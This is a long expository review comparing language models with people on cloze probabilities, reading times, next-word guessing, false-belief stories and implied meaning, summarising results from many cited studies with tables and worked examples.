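With 90 answers, every word that nobody gave has a probability of 1/290, or a surprisal of 8.2 bits, whether the word is slightly unusual or bizarre.

Nair and Oh investigated why language models usually predict reading times better than cloze probabilities do, even though cloze probabilities come from people's own guesses at the next word. GPT-2 Small's surprisals did better on four of six measures of reading time. The researchers then removed the model's advantages one at a time. For each context, they sampled as many words from GPT-2 as there were human answers and calculated probabilities by counting them. With these coarser estimates, GPT-2 no longer did better than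 cloze. Its fit also worsened when they merged words with similar meanings, such as "couch" and "sofa", or when they stopped it from distinguishing among rare words.

Much of GPT-2's advantage thus comes from having a precise probability for every word, not necessarily from expecting the same words people do. A cloze study with far more participants might do better than existing ones. But participants could still take their time and give only one answer, whereas readers form expectations quickly and may consider several words at once.

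### Larger models come closer to people's answers

In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) tested how well language models predict the cloze answers themselves. They used 3,085 sentence beginnings written by psycholinguists, each with at least 100 human answers, and Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the sentence about bees, people's five most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The 160-million-parameter model's top five included "swarm" and "bee", but also "new" and "pest". The largest model's top five included "swarm", "bee" and "colony", plus two fragments that were probably the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp".

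The match to human answers generally improved with model size. It also improved with training, though with diminishing returns and some decline at the end. Even the best model's probabilities had a correlation of only 0.49 with the human ones. Another measure was how much words' neighbors in meaning among the model's answers overlapped with their neighbors among people's answers. This overlap changed little with size, from 48.7 percent for a 70-million-parameter model to 49.8 percent for the largest.

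Larger models also relied less on short word sequences. The 70-million-parameter model's ranking of words had a correlation of 0.57 with a ranking based on sequences of up to five words. The correlation was 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and only 0.18 for people's answers. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that completing a sentence draws more on meaning and the wider context than reading does. Their result for cloze answers is a counterpart to Michaelov and Bergen's result for the N400.

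Even the best model underestimated the most popular human answers, giving words that three out of four people supplied an average probability of about 0.25. Jacobs and Grobol treat this as an error in the model, but it could also come from how people answer. If everyone thought "hive" had a 40 percent chance of coming next and every other word had less, they might all write "hive", and its cloze probability (the share of people who supply it) would be 1. A model trained on text learns how often writers use each continuation, which may differ from how often people choose it as their single best guess.

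Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in an earlier comparison, *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, concluded that the models' predictions didn't match people's answers in wording or meaning. The newer results show that the match improves with model size, but they don't contradict the finding that it is poor.

### People against models at guessing the next word

Matching people's guesses is different from guessing correctly, which models have done better than people for years. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people play a game in which they guessed a passage from the web one token at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. The players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and members of a Facebook group, so most were not typical readers.

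The players averaged 29 percent accuracy over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, released in 2020, reached 56 percent on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters was more accurate than every player. Practice did not help much. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens scored between 26 and 32 percent.

Part of the gap arose because many tokens in the game are fragments of words, which people are not used to guessing. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. They also cite a 2022 study led by Ariel Goldstein, in which 50 people predicted a podcast transcript with 28 percent accuracy, compared with 36 percent for GPT-2.

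Accuracy takes only the top guess into account, so the researchers also tried to estimate people's perplexity. Nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two of them. If *r*(*x*) is how many times as likely as the true token a person considers token *x*, then

P(true token) = 1 / Σ *r*(*x*)

where the sum includes the true token itself. Suppose there are just three options. The true word is "blue", "clear" seems half as likely, and "refrigerator" seems impossible. The sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, so this person gave "blue" a probability of 2/3. In the experiment, 54 people compared the true token with alternatives drawn from GPT-2 Small, and the researchers estimated the full sum from those comparisons.

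By this estimate, people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 Small. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 120 positions in the text, and people had to choose among 11 fixed levels of confidence. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand. A person who is bad at stating probabilities would do badly on this test even if they had good expectations about what comes next in the text.

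People still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and benefits from knowing many facts and habits of style. The players could presumably follow most of the passages and had some idea of what the writers meant, yet they guessed fewer than a third of the tokens. A model can therefore predict the next word far more accurately than people do without understanding the writer's meaning any better.

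### Different measures or different sentences?

The table shows how the fit to each human measure changes as models get larger. The first six rows use the models' word probabilities, and the last uses their internal vectors.

| Human measure | Material | Fit of larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Eye-tracking and self-paced reading | Ordinary English prose | Worse |
| Maze task | Stories | Worse |
| fMRI | Stories and short passages | Worse |
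| Self-paced reading | Sentences written for an experiment | Better |
| N400 | Sentences written for experiments | Better in most data sets |
| Cloze answers | Sentences written for experiments | Better |
| fMRI, from internal vectors | Spoken stories | Better up to about 3 billion parameters |

Michaelov and Bergen's explanation is about what each measure responds to. Kuribayashi and colleagues' results support it, since gaze durations match earlier layers and the N400 generally matches later ones. But the fMRI results are hard to reconcile with it. Scans of the brain's language regions over several seconds should also reflect the processing of meaning, yet larger models' surprisals fit them worse.

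*Revenge of the Fallen?* suggests another explanation, that the type of text matters more than the measure. All six of its N400 data sets used sentences that experimenters wrote to vary in predictability. Most reading-time data sets, like the recordings of the Natural Stories, use connected prose.

Two of the data sets in that study help separate the explanations. One, by Trevor Brothers and Gina Kuperberg, contains self-paced reading times for constructed sentences. For example, "glasses" is easy to predict in "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear glasses" and hard to predict in "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear glasses". Models with lower perplexity fit these reading times significantly better, just as they fit the N400 better. The other data set contains response times from the Maze task, which forces people to use the context and so should depend on meaning more than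 ordinary reading does. But the task used the Natural Stories texts, and larger models fit the response times worse. In both cases, the direction of the trend varies with the kind of sentence, not the kind of response.

A plausible reason is that constructed sentences vary mostly in how well a word suits a short context, which larger models judge better. These sentences contain few names or facts that a model could know and a reader could not. Stories and newspaper articles contain many more, so a large model's extra knowledge would worsen its fit there.

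The evidence for this explanation is thin, though. It relies heavily on the Brothers and Kuperberg data, which also differ from the other reading times because they cover three words at once. In those data, the trend with model size, as opposed to perplexity, was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Larger models fit reading times better on the Chinese detective novel, so connected prose doesn't always produce a decline. The fMRI results might change with a control for word frequency.

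A better test would compare the N400 with reading times from the same people reading the same ordinary text. The ZuCo corpus, which Kuribayashi and colleagues used, contains such recordings. If larger models fit its N400 data better and its gaze durations worse, the difference would have to come from the measures. If they fit both worse, the improvement in N400 fit found so far probably comes from testing on sentences that experimenters wrote.

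## Stories about false beliefs

Reading times, brain responses and guesses at the next word all reflect what a reader expects. Tracking what somebody else believes is harder, because a model has to distinguish what the text has revealed from what a character knows. Psychologists test this with the false-belief task. Larger language models do better at it and give answers more like people's, but some of their success comes from how they respond to the word "thinks".

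### One passage and two words

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy named Maxi, who goes out to play after he and his mother have put some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While he is out, she moves it to a green one. The children had to point to where Maxi would look for it. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds chose the blue cupboard, compared with 57 percent of those aged four to six and 86 percent of those aged six to nine. A child who points to the blue cupboard is treating Maxi's belief as separate from the facts, rather than reporting where the chocolate is.

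In a version written for language models, David and Marta buy wine for a party, and David puts it in the garage. While he is out getting snacks, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes back and wants to serve it. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the right continuation is "garage". In the true-belief version, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the right continuation is "fridge".

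A base model needs no question or instructions for this test. Researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the two locations:

log odds = log₂ [P(garage) / P(fridge)]

If "garage" has a probability of 0.4 and "fridge" 0.1, the log odds are 2. A positive value means that the model gives the original location the higher probability, which is correct if David was away and wrong if he watched.

A model might favor "garage" only because the passage mentioned it first or last. To rule this out, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used 192 passages, made up of 12 stories in 16 versions each. The versions varied which location was mentioned first, which was mentioned last, whether the character saw the move, and whether the last sentence used "thinks" or an action, as in "David goes to get the wine from the". Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested 41 open models from five families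 and compared them with 613 people who had each completed one passage.

### Larger models come closer to people

Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character knew, meaning that their log odds shifted toward the new location when the character had watched the move. Sensitivity is a weaker standard than accuracy. A model that always favors "garage", but less strongly when David has watched, is sensitive but gets every true-belief passage wrong. The most accurate models, 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, got 74.5 percent of the passages right, compared with 82.7 percent for people. The 41 models averaged 56.4 percent, not far above guessing.

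Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 8 more percentage points of accuracy. The trend was uneven. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored lower than the 13-billion-parameter one, and none of seven other models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, scored above 73.4 percent.

Large models also need a lot of training to track false beliefs. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested OLMo 2 and Pythia on the same passages at different points in their training. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2, which had trained on far more text. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in training. Pythia's surprisals fit human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, but it still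 couldn't track false beliefs after 300 billion.

Trott and colleagues also measured how well each model's log odds matched people's answers, passage by passage. The best model accounted for 26 percent of the variation. Even a perfect model of people would have scored well below 100 percent, because 613 answers spread over 192 passages is only about three per passage. Larger models matched people better, even after the researchers accounted for whether the character saw the move.

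This trend is the opposite of the one for reading times in English. One likely reason is that these models are still worse than people at the task, so any improvement brings them closer to human performance. The fit could decline here too once models do better than people. People who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that an ignorant character will look there. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no trace of this bias in GPT-5. In every condition, the model gave a probability of about 100 percent to the location that fit the character's belief, where a person would have been less sure.

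### What the word "thinks" does

Both people and models chose the original location more often after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after a phrase about looking for the wine or fetching it. This tendency makes their answers more accurate when David's belief is false and less accurate when it is true.

Trott and colleagues' explanation is that writers seldom use "thinks" for something they know is true. "Alex thinks the shop is open" suggests that the shop may be closed, because otherwise the writer would have written "knows". A model trained on many such sentences could learn to predict a mistaken belief after "thinks" without working out what the character saw.

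The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range, so the statistics of text are enough, in principle, to produce it. The effect of what the character had seen was larger in people than in any of the models, and no model's log odds could fully account for it. Trott and colleagues conclude that people may rely on something besides language to track beliefs, especially since the models were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Their conclusion applies to the models they tested, and a stronger text predictor might match people.

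Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same 192 passages to 17 open models and found that larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. The table shows OLMo 2's percentage of correct answers at the end of its main training on text.

| What the character saw, and the last sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| Missed the move, action | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
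| Watched the move, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| Watched the move, action | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |

After "thinks", the model was right 94 percent of the time when David was away and had a false belief, but only 19 percent of the time when he had watched. In the other 81 percent of those cases, it still chose the original location, so most of its success on the false-belief passages came from the verb.

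The gap between those two percentages measures how much the model's output depends on David's knowledge. Averaged over both kinds of last sentence, the gap grows from 3 points in the smallest model to 15, 28 and 46 in the larger ones. People's accuracy of 82.7 percent corresponds to a gap of about 65 points. Larger models have a stronger bias toward mistaken beliefs, but their output also depends more on what the character saw.

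Two further tests confirm the influence of the verb. Kouwenhoven and colleagues computed the average difference in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's internal activity between "thinks" passages and action passages, then added that difference to the model's activity as it processed other action passages. Accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones, as if the passages had contained "thinks". Rivière and colleagues asked about Marta, who moved the wine herself and so can't be wrong about where it is. After "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion-parameter model still favored "garage". Its answers about Marta also depended on whether David had seen the move.

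The same model learned to report the object's first and last locations before it could handle false beliefs. That order makes sense, because working out what David missed requires knowing what happened. But when asked who had put the object in its first location, the model tended to name the wrong character, even though it tracked the right one's beliefs best. Rivière and colleagues suggest that it may have several overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability to reason about minds.

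### Small changes to the story

Long before these studies, critics had argued that models pass false-belief tests by recognizing a familiar kind of story. In 2023 Michal Kosinski tested GPT-3.5 on 40 scenarios, and it predicted the false belief nine times out of ten, about as often as a seven-year-old, according to Discover Magazine's *Have AI Language Models Achieved Theory of Mind?*. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) showed that small changes to the tests could reverse such results.

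In one scenario, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label because they can't see inside. Ullman made the bag transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the person can now see the popcorn and has no false belief, but that GPT-3.5 often answered as if the bag were still opaque. Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average score.

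But a wrong answer about the transparent bag may not come from a failure to represent beliefs, because the model also has to infer that a person looking at the bag sees what is in it. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, rewrote the stories to make such inferences explicit, and the models did much better. So at least some of the errors came from weak common sense about objects.

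Melanie Sclar and others made the problem more general in 2025 with ExploreToM, a program that generates stories in which characters enter, leave, move things and talk to each other. It keeps track of who knows what to work out the right answers. The Decoder's *Language models still can't pass complex theory of mind tests, Meta shows* reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 9 percent right and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters got none right. The program searches for stories that are hard for models, so these scores exaggerate how often a model would fail on a typical story of this kind.

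Adults sometimes fail altered versions of these tests too, as a 2024 study led by James Strachan found. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) cite that study in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* and consider it unsettled whether fragility separates models from humans. Even on plain passages like the wine-and-garage one, people gave wrong answers about one time in six, and nobody concludes from this that they lack a concept of belief. This defense of the models works only if people and models fail at similar rates and for similar reasons, so both need to take the same altered tests.

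### Frontier models in 2026

Current models do far better than those Ullman and Sclar tested, though their results vary with the test. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested several models, including GPT-5 and Claude, on 14 new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because newer models might have seen his stories during training. When Claude was allowed to reason step by step before answering, it got full marks on ten stories and none on the other four. Without that reasoning, it earned 7 of the 10 points available on those ten.

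All the models did badly on the same four stories. In two of them, the object was in a transparent container. In the other two, it was on top of something rather than inside it. For example, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase in the same room. Claude predicted that Adu would look on the chest, and in its reasoning it called the story a classic false-belief task. The expected answer is the suitcase, because Adu would see the flower when he walked in. De Haan and colleagues think the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. The scores are rough because there were only two stories for each alteration. The models date from 2025.

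A later test, FANToM (2023), uses conversations that people join and leave. It asks several questions about who knows what in each conversation, and its strictest score counts a conversation only if every answer is right. People scored 87.5 in the original study, and GPT-4 scored 12.3 that year. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran a fifth of the benchmark in 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60.

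In one of the errors, Claude Opus 4.8 answered that a latecomer knew a story someone had told before he arrived. But some of the benchmark's answers are doubtful. In one conversation, a man greets Nina as "Elena", the name of someone who had been there earlier. The benchmark's answer is that he believes Nina missed what he had said. A model was marked wrong for answering otherwise because he seemed to have mistaken her for Elena. The rerun also used a different grading method from the one used for the human score, so the 20-point gap is only approximate.

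Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had models use beliefs in a game instead of answering questions about them. Two copies of a model must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one plays a gardener and the other a chef, and the words are "soil", "oven", "basil" and "time". If both know each other's job, they should choose "basil", which suits both. If only the gardener knows the other's job, the gardener should choose "oven", because the chef has no reason to think of plants. If neither knows, both should ignore their own jobs and choose "time".

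Gemini 3.1 Pro matched on the right word nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models, all smaller, did so only 20 to 30 percent of the time in the second. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini had trouble unless prompted to reflect on what its partner knew. Gemini had written the word lists, which may have made them easier for it.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) turned ExploreToM into a demanding planning task, in which the player chooses actions that will give a character a particular belief. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80 percent of the time, 25 percentage points more than people, but was less consistent across contexts than they were. The other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse than people.

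The best models no longer score as low as 0 or 9 percent, but they still track beliefs less reliably than people do in some settings. It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from predicting text, because GPT-5 and its successors have also had extensive further training, much of it in step-by-step reasoning. De Haan and colleagues think this training mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that in smaller open models it strengthened the bias tied to "thinks".

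### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Whether a model passes false-belief tests by recognizing a type of story or by tracking beliefs depends partly on its internal processing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study of two models with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained simple classifiers that could identify, from the models' internal activity, both what the main character believed and what was true. The models therefore contained both pieces of information, but the classifiers can't show how the models used them.

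In November 2026, Sahin and colleagues went further by changing the model's internal activity and observing the effect on its answer. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Their main model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, has 1,920 attention heads across 48 layers.

In one of their stories, Alice passes a taco truck on Elm Avenue and plans to come back to it. Once she is out of sight, the owner drives it to Juniper Lane. The model should answer "Elm Avenue" when asked where Alice would go. In a matched story, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and moves to Elm Avenue while Alice watches. The answer is again "Elm Avenue", but this time her belief is true.

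The researchers ran the model on the first story and recorded what one head produced at the last token. Then they ran it on the second story with that recording in place of the head's own output. If the head registers that Alice's belief has come apart from the world, the swap should push the model toward the truck's old location in the second story, Juniper Lane. That is the wrong answer to both stories, so a head that merely carried the answer "Elm" could not produce the shift. The score for each head is

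[L(Juniper) − L(Elm)] with the swap − [L(Juniper) − L(Elm)] without it

where L is the model's score for a word before softmax. If the difference was −6 without the swap and −2 with it, the head scores 4.

The heads with the strongest effects were mostly in layers 29 to 35. These heads register what Sahin and colleagues call divergence, a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world. Swaps between stories with different answers but the same state of knowledge identified another group of heads, mostly in layers 36 to 46, which retrieves the answer. The two groups shared only five heads. When a swap changed both the divergence and the answer, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (correlation 0.98). Google's Gemma-2-27B-it showed the same split between these two functions.

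The researchers then removed the person. In one set of stories, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the question is which street the picture shows. In another set, there is no story at all, only a few lines of Python such as:

a = ['R', 'G']
b = a.copy()
a[1] = 'S'

Here `b` is a separate copy, so `b[1]` is still `'G'`, just as Alice still believes the truck is on Elm Avenue. If the second line were `b = a`, both names would refer to the same list, and `b[1]` would be `'S'`.

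Largely the same heads responded to the mismatch in all three tasks. Their effects in the belief task correlated at 0.76 with their effects in the photograph task and at 0.87 with those in the code task. In a stronger test, the researchers took 22 of the belief heads and measured the average difference in their output between matching and mismatching cases in each task. They then added the difference from one task while the model worked on another. The table shows how far this moved the model toward the other answer, as a percentage of the shift produced by the task's own difference.

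| Difference taken from | Tested on beliefs | Tested on photographs | Tested on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 68 | 36 |
| Photographs | 111 | 100 | 39 |
| Code | 75 | 23 | 100 |

A signal taken from photographs changed the model's answers about Alice at least as much as one taken from other stories about beliefs. Transfer was weaker in the other directions, particularly from code to photographs, so the model uses partly the same mechanism for all three tasks.

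The outdated location always came first in the stories, so these heads might have been tracking word order. Tests with Python code, in which the researchers varied or matched the position of the answer, make that unlikely. But the signal is not the only influence on the model's answer. When the researchers subtracted it from the model's activity in false-belief stories, the answer heads attended more to the truck's current location, but the model switched its answer only 5 percent of the time. When they added it to the model's activity in true-belief stories, the model gave the outdated answer 31 percent of the time.

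### Does a general mechanism count against modeling minds?

These results make it unlikely that the two models had just memorized false-belief stories, since a memorized story would not help with Python lists. They also weaken the case that the models have a concept of mind. Photographs have no beliefs, so a mechanism that handles photographs as well as it handles beliefs is no evidence that a model distinguishes minds from other records of the world.

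People seem to use a dedicated mechanism for reasoning about false beliefs. In brain scans, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs, although some researchers dispute how specialized it is. Hu, Sosa and Ullman distinguish between matching people's answers and matching their computation. A language model could match people's answers using a general mechanism, but if people do use a dedicated one, that counts against the model matching their computation.

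Still, a belief is partly a record that can go out of date. A system that keeps Alice's belief separate from the facts and uses it to predict where she will go has captured something true about her, even if the same method also works for things other than beliefs. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a formal account of how reasoning about minds could work, also describes a mechanism that is not tied to any one domain. The mechanism uses the information that has reached a person to build small candidate models of what that person believes.

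Detecting a mismatch can't be the whole process, either. For a photograph, the model only needs to know whether the picture or the move came first, but for Alice it also has to work out that she was out of sight and therefore missed the move. Sahin and colleagues cite work by Nikhil Prakash and others, who found a signal in a model that depends on whether one character can see what another does. This step might use circuits specific to people and their beliefs, which Sahin and colleagues say they have not ruled out.

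Beliefs also change in ways that photographs don't. For example, a friend can tell Jake to ignore the "shoes" label on a box, and he will then expect toys inside. Sahin and colleagues used stories with a single change and two possible locations, and did not test messages, repeated updates or beliefs about beliefs. A mechanism that only compares a stored record with the present would not be enough for these cases. Frontier models handle many of them, so they must be doing something more, though it may be just as general.

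People predict what someone will do from both beliefs and desires. False-belief stories already include the desire, such as David wanting to serve the wine or Alice planning to buy tacos, so a model can pass the test without inferring what the characters want.

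## Meaning that is implied and not said

In a false-belief story, the reader learns everything that happened and has to infer only what a character knows. In conversation, speakers often leave their main point unsaid and rely on the listener to infer it. Models trained only to predict text now infer what the speaker meant considerably better than chance, and later training usually improves their answers. It is harder to tell whether that training teaches models to make the inference or only leads them to use an ability they already have.

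### What the listener has to work out

One kind of implied meaning is the indirect request. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which Nate is on his way to the door when his wife asks, "Are you going out?" and points to a full garbage bag. Her question is literally about his plans. But she can probably see that he is leaving, so Nate has to infer from her pointing at the bag that she wants him to take the garbage with him.

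Another kind is implicature, in which a speaker suggests something without stating it. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Esther, who asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" He replies, "I have to work." To conclude that he means no, Esther has to assume that he is answering her question and know that working on Friday would keep him away. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences in 1975 by proposing that listeners expect speakers to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. When a reply seems to miss the point, they look for a meaning that would make it fit. Whether Juan is sorry to miss the party is a further question about his goals.

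Predicting text could teach a model to understand some implied meanings. Hu and colleagues point out that writers rarely explain an indirect request but may describe what happens next. For example, after a character says "It's cold in here", somebody might close the window. A model that learns to expect this has connected the remark with the outcome the speaker wanted, though it may not represent the speaker's desire.

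### The first tests

Ruis and colleagues turned 600 exchanges like Esther and Juan's into pairs of texts that differ in one word. A model is right about Juan if

P("… which means no") > P("… which means yes")

Guessing would score 50 percent. Without examples, base models did little better. GPT-3 scored 57.7 percent and a version of OPT scored 61.0, while people averaged 86.2. Some models with further training on varied instructions did much better. GPT-4 scored 81.8 percent, and 86.5 percent when it saw five worked examples and reasoned step by step. With that help, it usually understood an exchange that models persistently got wrong. Someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and hears, "You can't rely on it," which means that there is a bus but it may not come.

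Ruis and colleagues concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced this kind of understanding. They extrapolated that GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would need 642 billion to match people. But OpenAI had not published how it trained its tuned models, so their advantage could have had causes other than tuning. The cleanest comparison was between Cohere's base model and its tuned version. Without examples, the base model scored 58.5 percent and the tuned model 60.2 percent. With five examples in the prompt, the base model scored 65.1 percent and the tuned model 75.4 percent.

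Hu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test seven kinds of language, including indirect requests, irony and jokes. In one question, Nate's wife asks if he is going out. One wrong answer was the literal reading, that she wants to know his plans. Another, that she wants him to bring his friends over, was only loosely related to going out. The best models came close to people on some tasks and, like people, chose the literal reading more often than the other wrong answers. An early GPT-3.5 model did worst on jokes, picking the right punchline 55 percent of the time. The only model in the study trained purely to predict the next word was the smallest GPT-2, which scored no better than chance, so the results could not separate the effects of tuning and size.

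### The same models before and after tuning

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison directly. It tested six models after each of three training stages: pretraining, supervised tuning on example answers, and preference training, which makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. It also tested four Qwen 3 base models, for a total of 22 model versions.

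The task was to explain a speaker's choice of words. In one item, a colleague asks, "Are you going to the gym?" The reply could be "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the first is a candid admission and the second is a joke. Each model had to explain what the speaker intended by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4o wrote the replies and a reference explanation for each, and three annotators approved them. GPT-4.1 graded the models' explanations from 1 to 10 against the references.

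Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6. After preference training, models generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations in pairs, and the table shows how often it preferred the one from the later training stage.

| Model | Supervised tuning over base | Preference training over supervised tuning | Preference training over base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7B | 73% | 80% | 89% |
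| OLMo 2, 13B | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo 2, 32B | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| OLMoE, 7B (1B active) | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 61% | 90% | 89% |

Model size helped too. Llama with 70 billion parameters won 66 percent of its comparisons with the 8-billion version. More training text apparently also helped. A Qwen 3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 6.48, while the 7-billion OLMo 2 scored 6.13. Qwen had trained on 36 trillion tokens and this OLMo on about 4 trillion, although the texts also differed in content.

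In the largest OLMo 2, supervised tuning did not help, and the base model beat the tuned version 57 percent of the time. *PUB* (2024), an earlier set of pragmatics tests, also found that instruction tuning improved small models but made little difference to large ones. Large base models may already have learned most of what supervised tuning teaches about a speaker's meaning. Preference training, by contrast, improved every model.

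The grades are a loose measure of understanding. GPT-4.1 gave 5 points to a base model that mistook a late guest's joke about being "fashionably late" for gratitude, so a model could average 6 and still misunderstand often. The averages also leave out answers that GPT-4.1 considered nonsense, which base models often produce. On the other hand, preference training teaches models to write the full, polished explanations that graders like, so part of its advantage may come from better writing. Two human raters mostly agreed with GPT-4.1 on a sample, but they may also have favored polished answers.

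Yu and colleagues avoided these problems when they gave newer base models the yes-or-no test from 2022, which requires no writing. Qwen 3 models scored 63.8 percent with 0.6 billion parameters, 67.3 with 1.7 billion and 69.5 with 4 billion. OLMo 2 scored 71.7, 70.5 and 75.5 percent at its three sizes. The largest OLMo 2 model closed about three-fifths of the gap between GPT-3 and people, with less than a fifth of GPT-3's parameters. Prediction alone gives models far more ability to interpret implied meaning than it seemed to in 2022, but how much more is uncertain, because the exchanges had been public since 2020 and may have been in the newer models' training text.

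### Learning the inference or acting on it

Tuning taught Cohere's model more than what form of answer a tester wants. Ruis and colleagues found that examples in the prompt mostly convey that format, since two tuned models did just as well when the examples had random answers. If tuning had added only the format, five examples should have closed the gap between Cohere's base model and its tuned version, but the base model was still 10 points behind. Tuning could have added the inference itself or a greater tendency to use knowledge the model already had, and we can't tell which from accuracy.

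*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity shows if someone writing about something they have done wants recognition or an evaluation. A simple classifier that read this activity identified the sender's wish every time, while a classifier that saw only which words occurred did no better than chance on new phrasings. Although the model had this information, by default its replies respected a wish for recognition only about 65 percent of the time, and otherwise offered feedback nobody had requested. When the researchers steered the model by altering its internal activity, it responded to the sender's wish.

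This failure occurred in three of the six models tested, and the paper suggests that some models may simply be more inclined to offer feedback. Tuning could well create this tendency, which would make a model less responsive to an intention it had already inferred. However, the experiment covered only one pair of intentions and did not track how models handled them across the stages of training.

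Models also recognize appropriate language more reliably than they produce it. A question such as "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" contains a false assumption, and a good answer rejects it. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026), most models were much better at judging whether an answer had accepted a false assumption than at rejecting one themselves.

Instructions sometimes bring out an ability that a model does not use by default. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested models on questions whose meaning depends on the situation. Better prompts raised the accuracy of GPT-5 Nano, a small model, from 41 to 73 percent. A prompt does not change a model's parameters, so the model must already have been capable of many of these inferences. But the prompts also supplied some of the reasoning, for example by telling the model to read the speaker charitably or to consider the literal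 question, the context and the speaker's intent in turn. The prompts had little or no effect on larger models.

These results make it likely that when a model seems not to understand, it sometimes does understand but fails to act on it. They don't show how much of the benefit of tuning comes from correcting that failure. To find that out, researchers would need to look for the same intention in the internal activity of a base model and its tuned version, then compare how each responds.

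### Current models

The early tests are now nearly too easy for the best current models. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight models the questions from Hu and colleagues' study, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 97 percent of the indirect requests and all the joke questions right. It scored 86 percent on the yes-or-no implicatures, about the same as people in the 2022 study. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 93 percent on indirect requests but only 66 percent on those implicatures, lower than some base models had scored under the earlier method of comparing probabilities. Results from a single test format can therefore mislead readers about what a model understands.

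The researchers also wrote questions about longer exchanges from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. All eight models did worse on these than on short, purpose-written items of the same kinds, and most did worse than native speakers. Gemini did better than the ten English speakers on all three kinds of question:

| English dialogue | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Native speakers |
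|---|---|---|
| Humor | 78% | 66% |
| Irony | 95% | 85% |
| Broken rules of conversation | 87% | 79% |

There were only 20 items of each kind. The right answer to a humor question was the original punchline, and although the researchers changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes, they kept the wording of the dialogue. A model that had memorized the script could therefore have recognized the joke.

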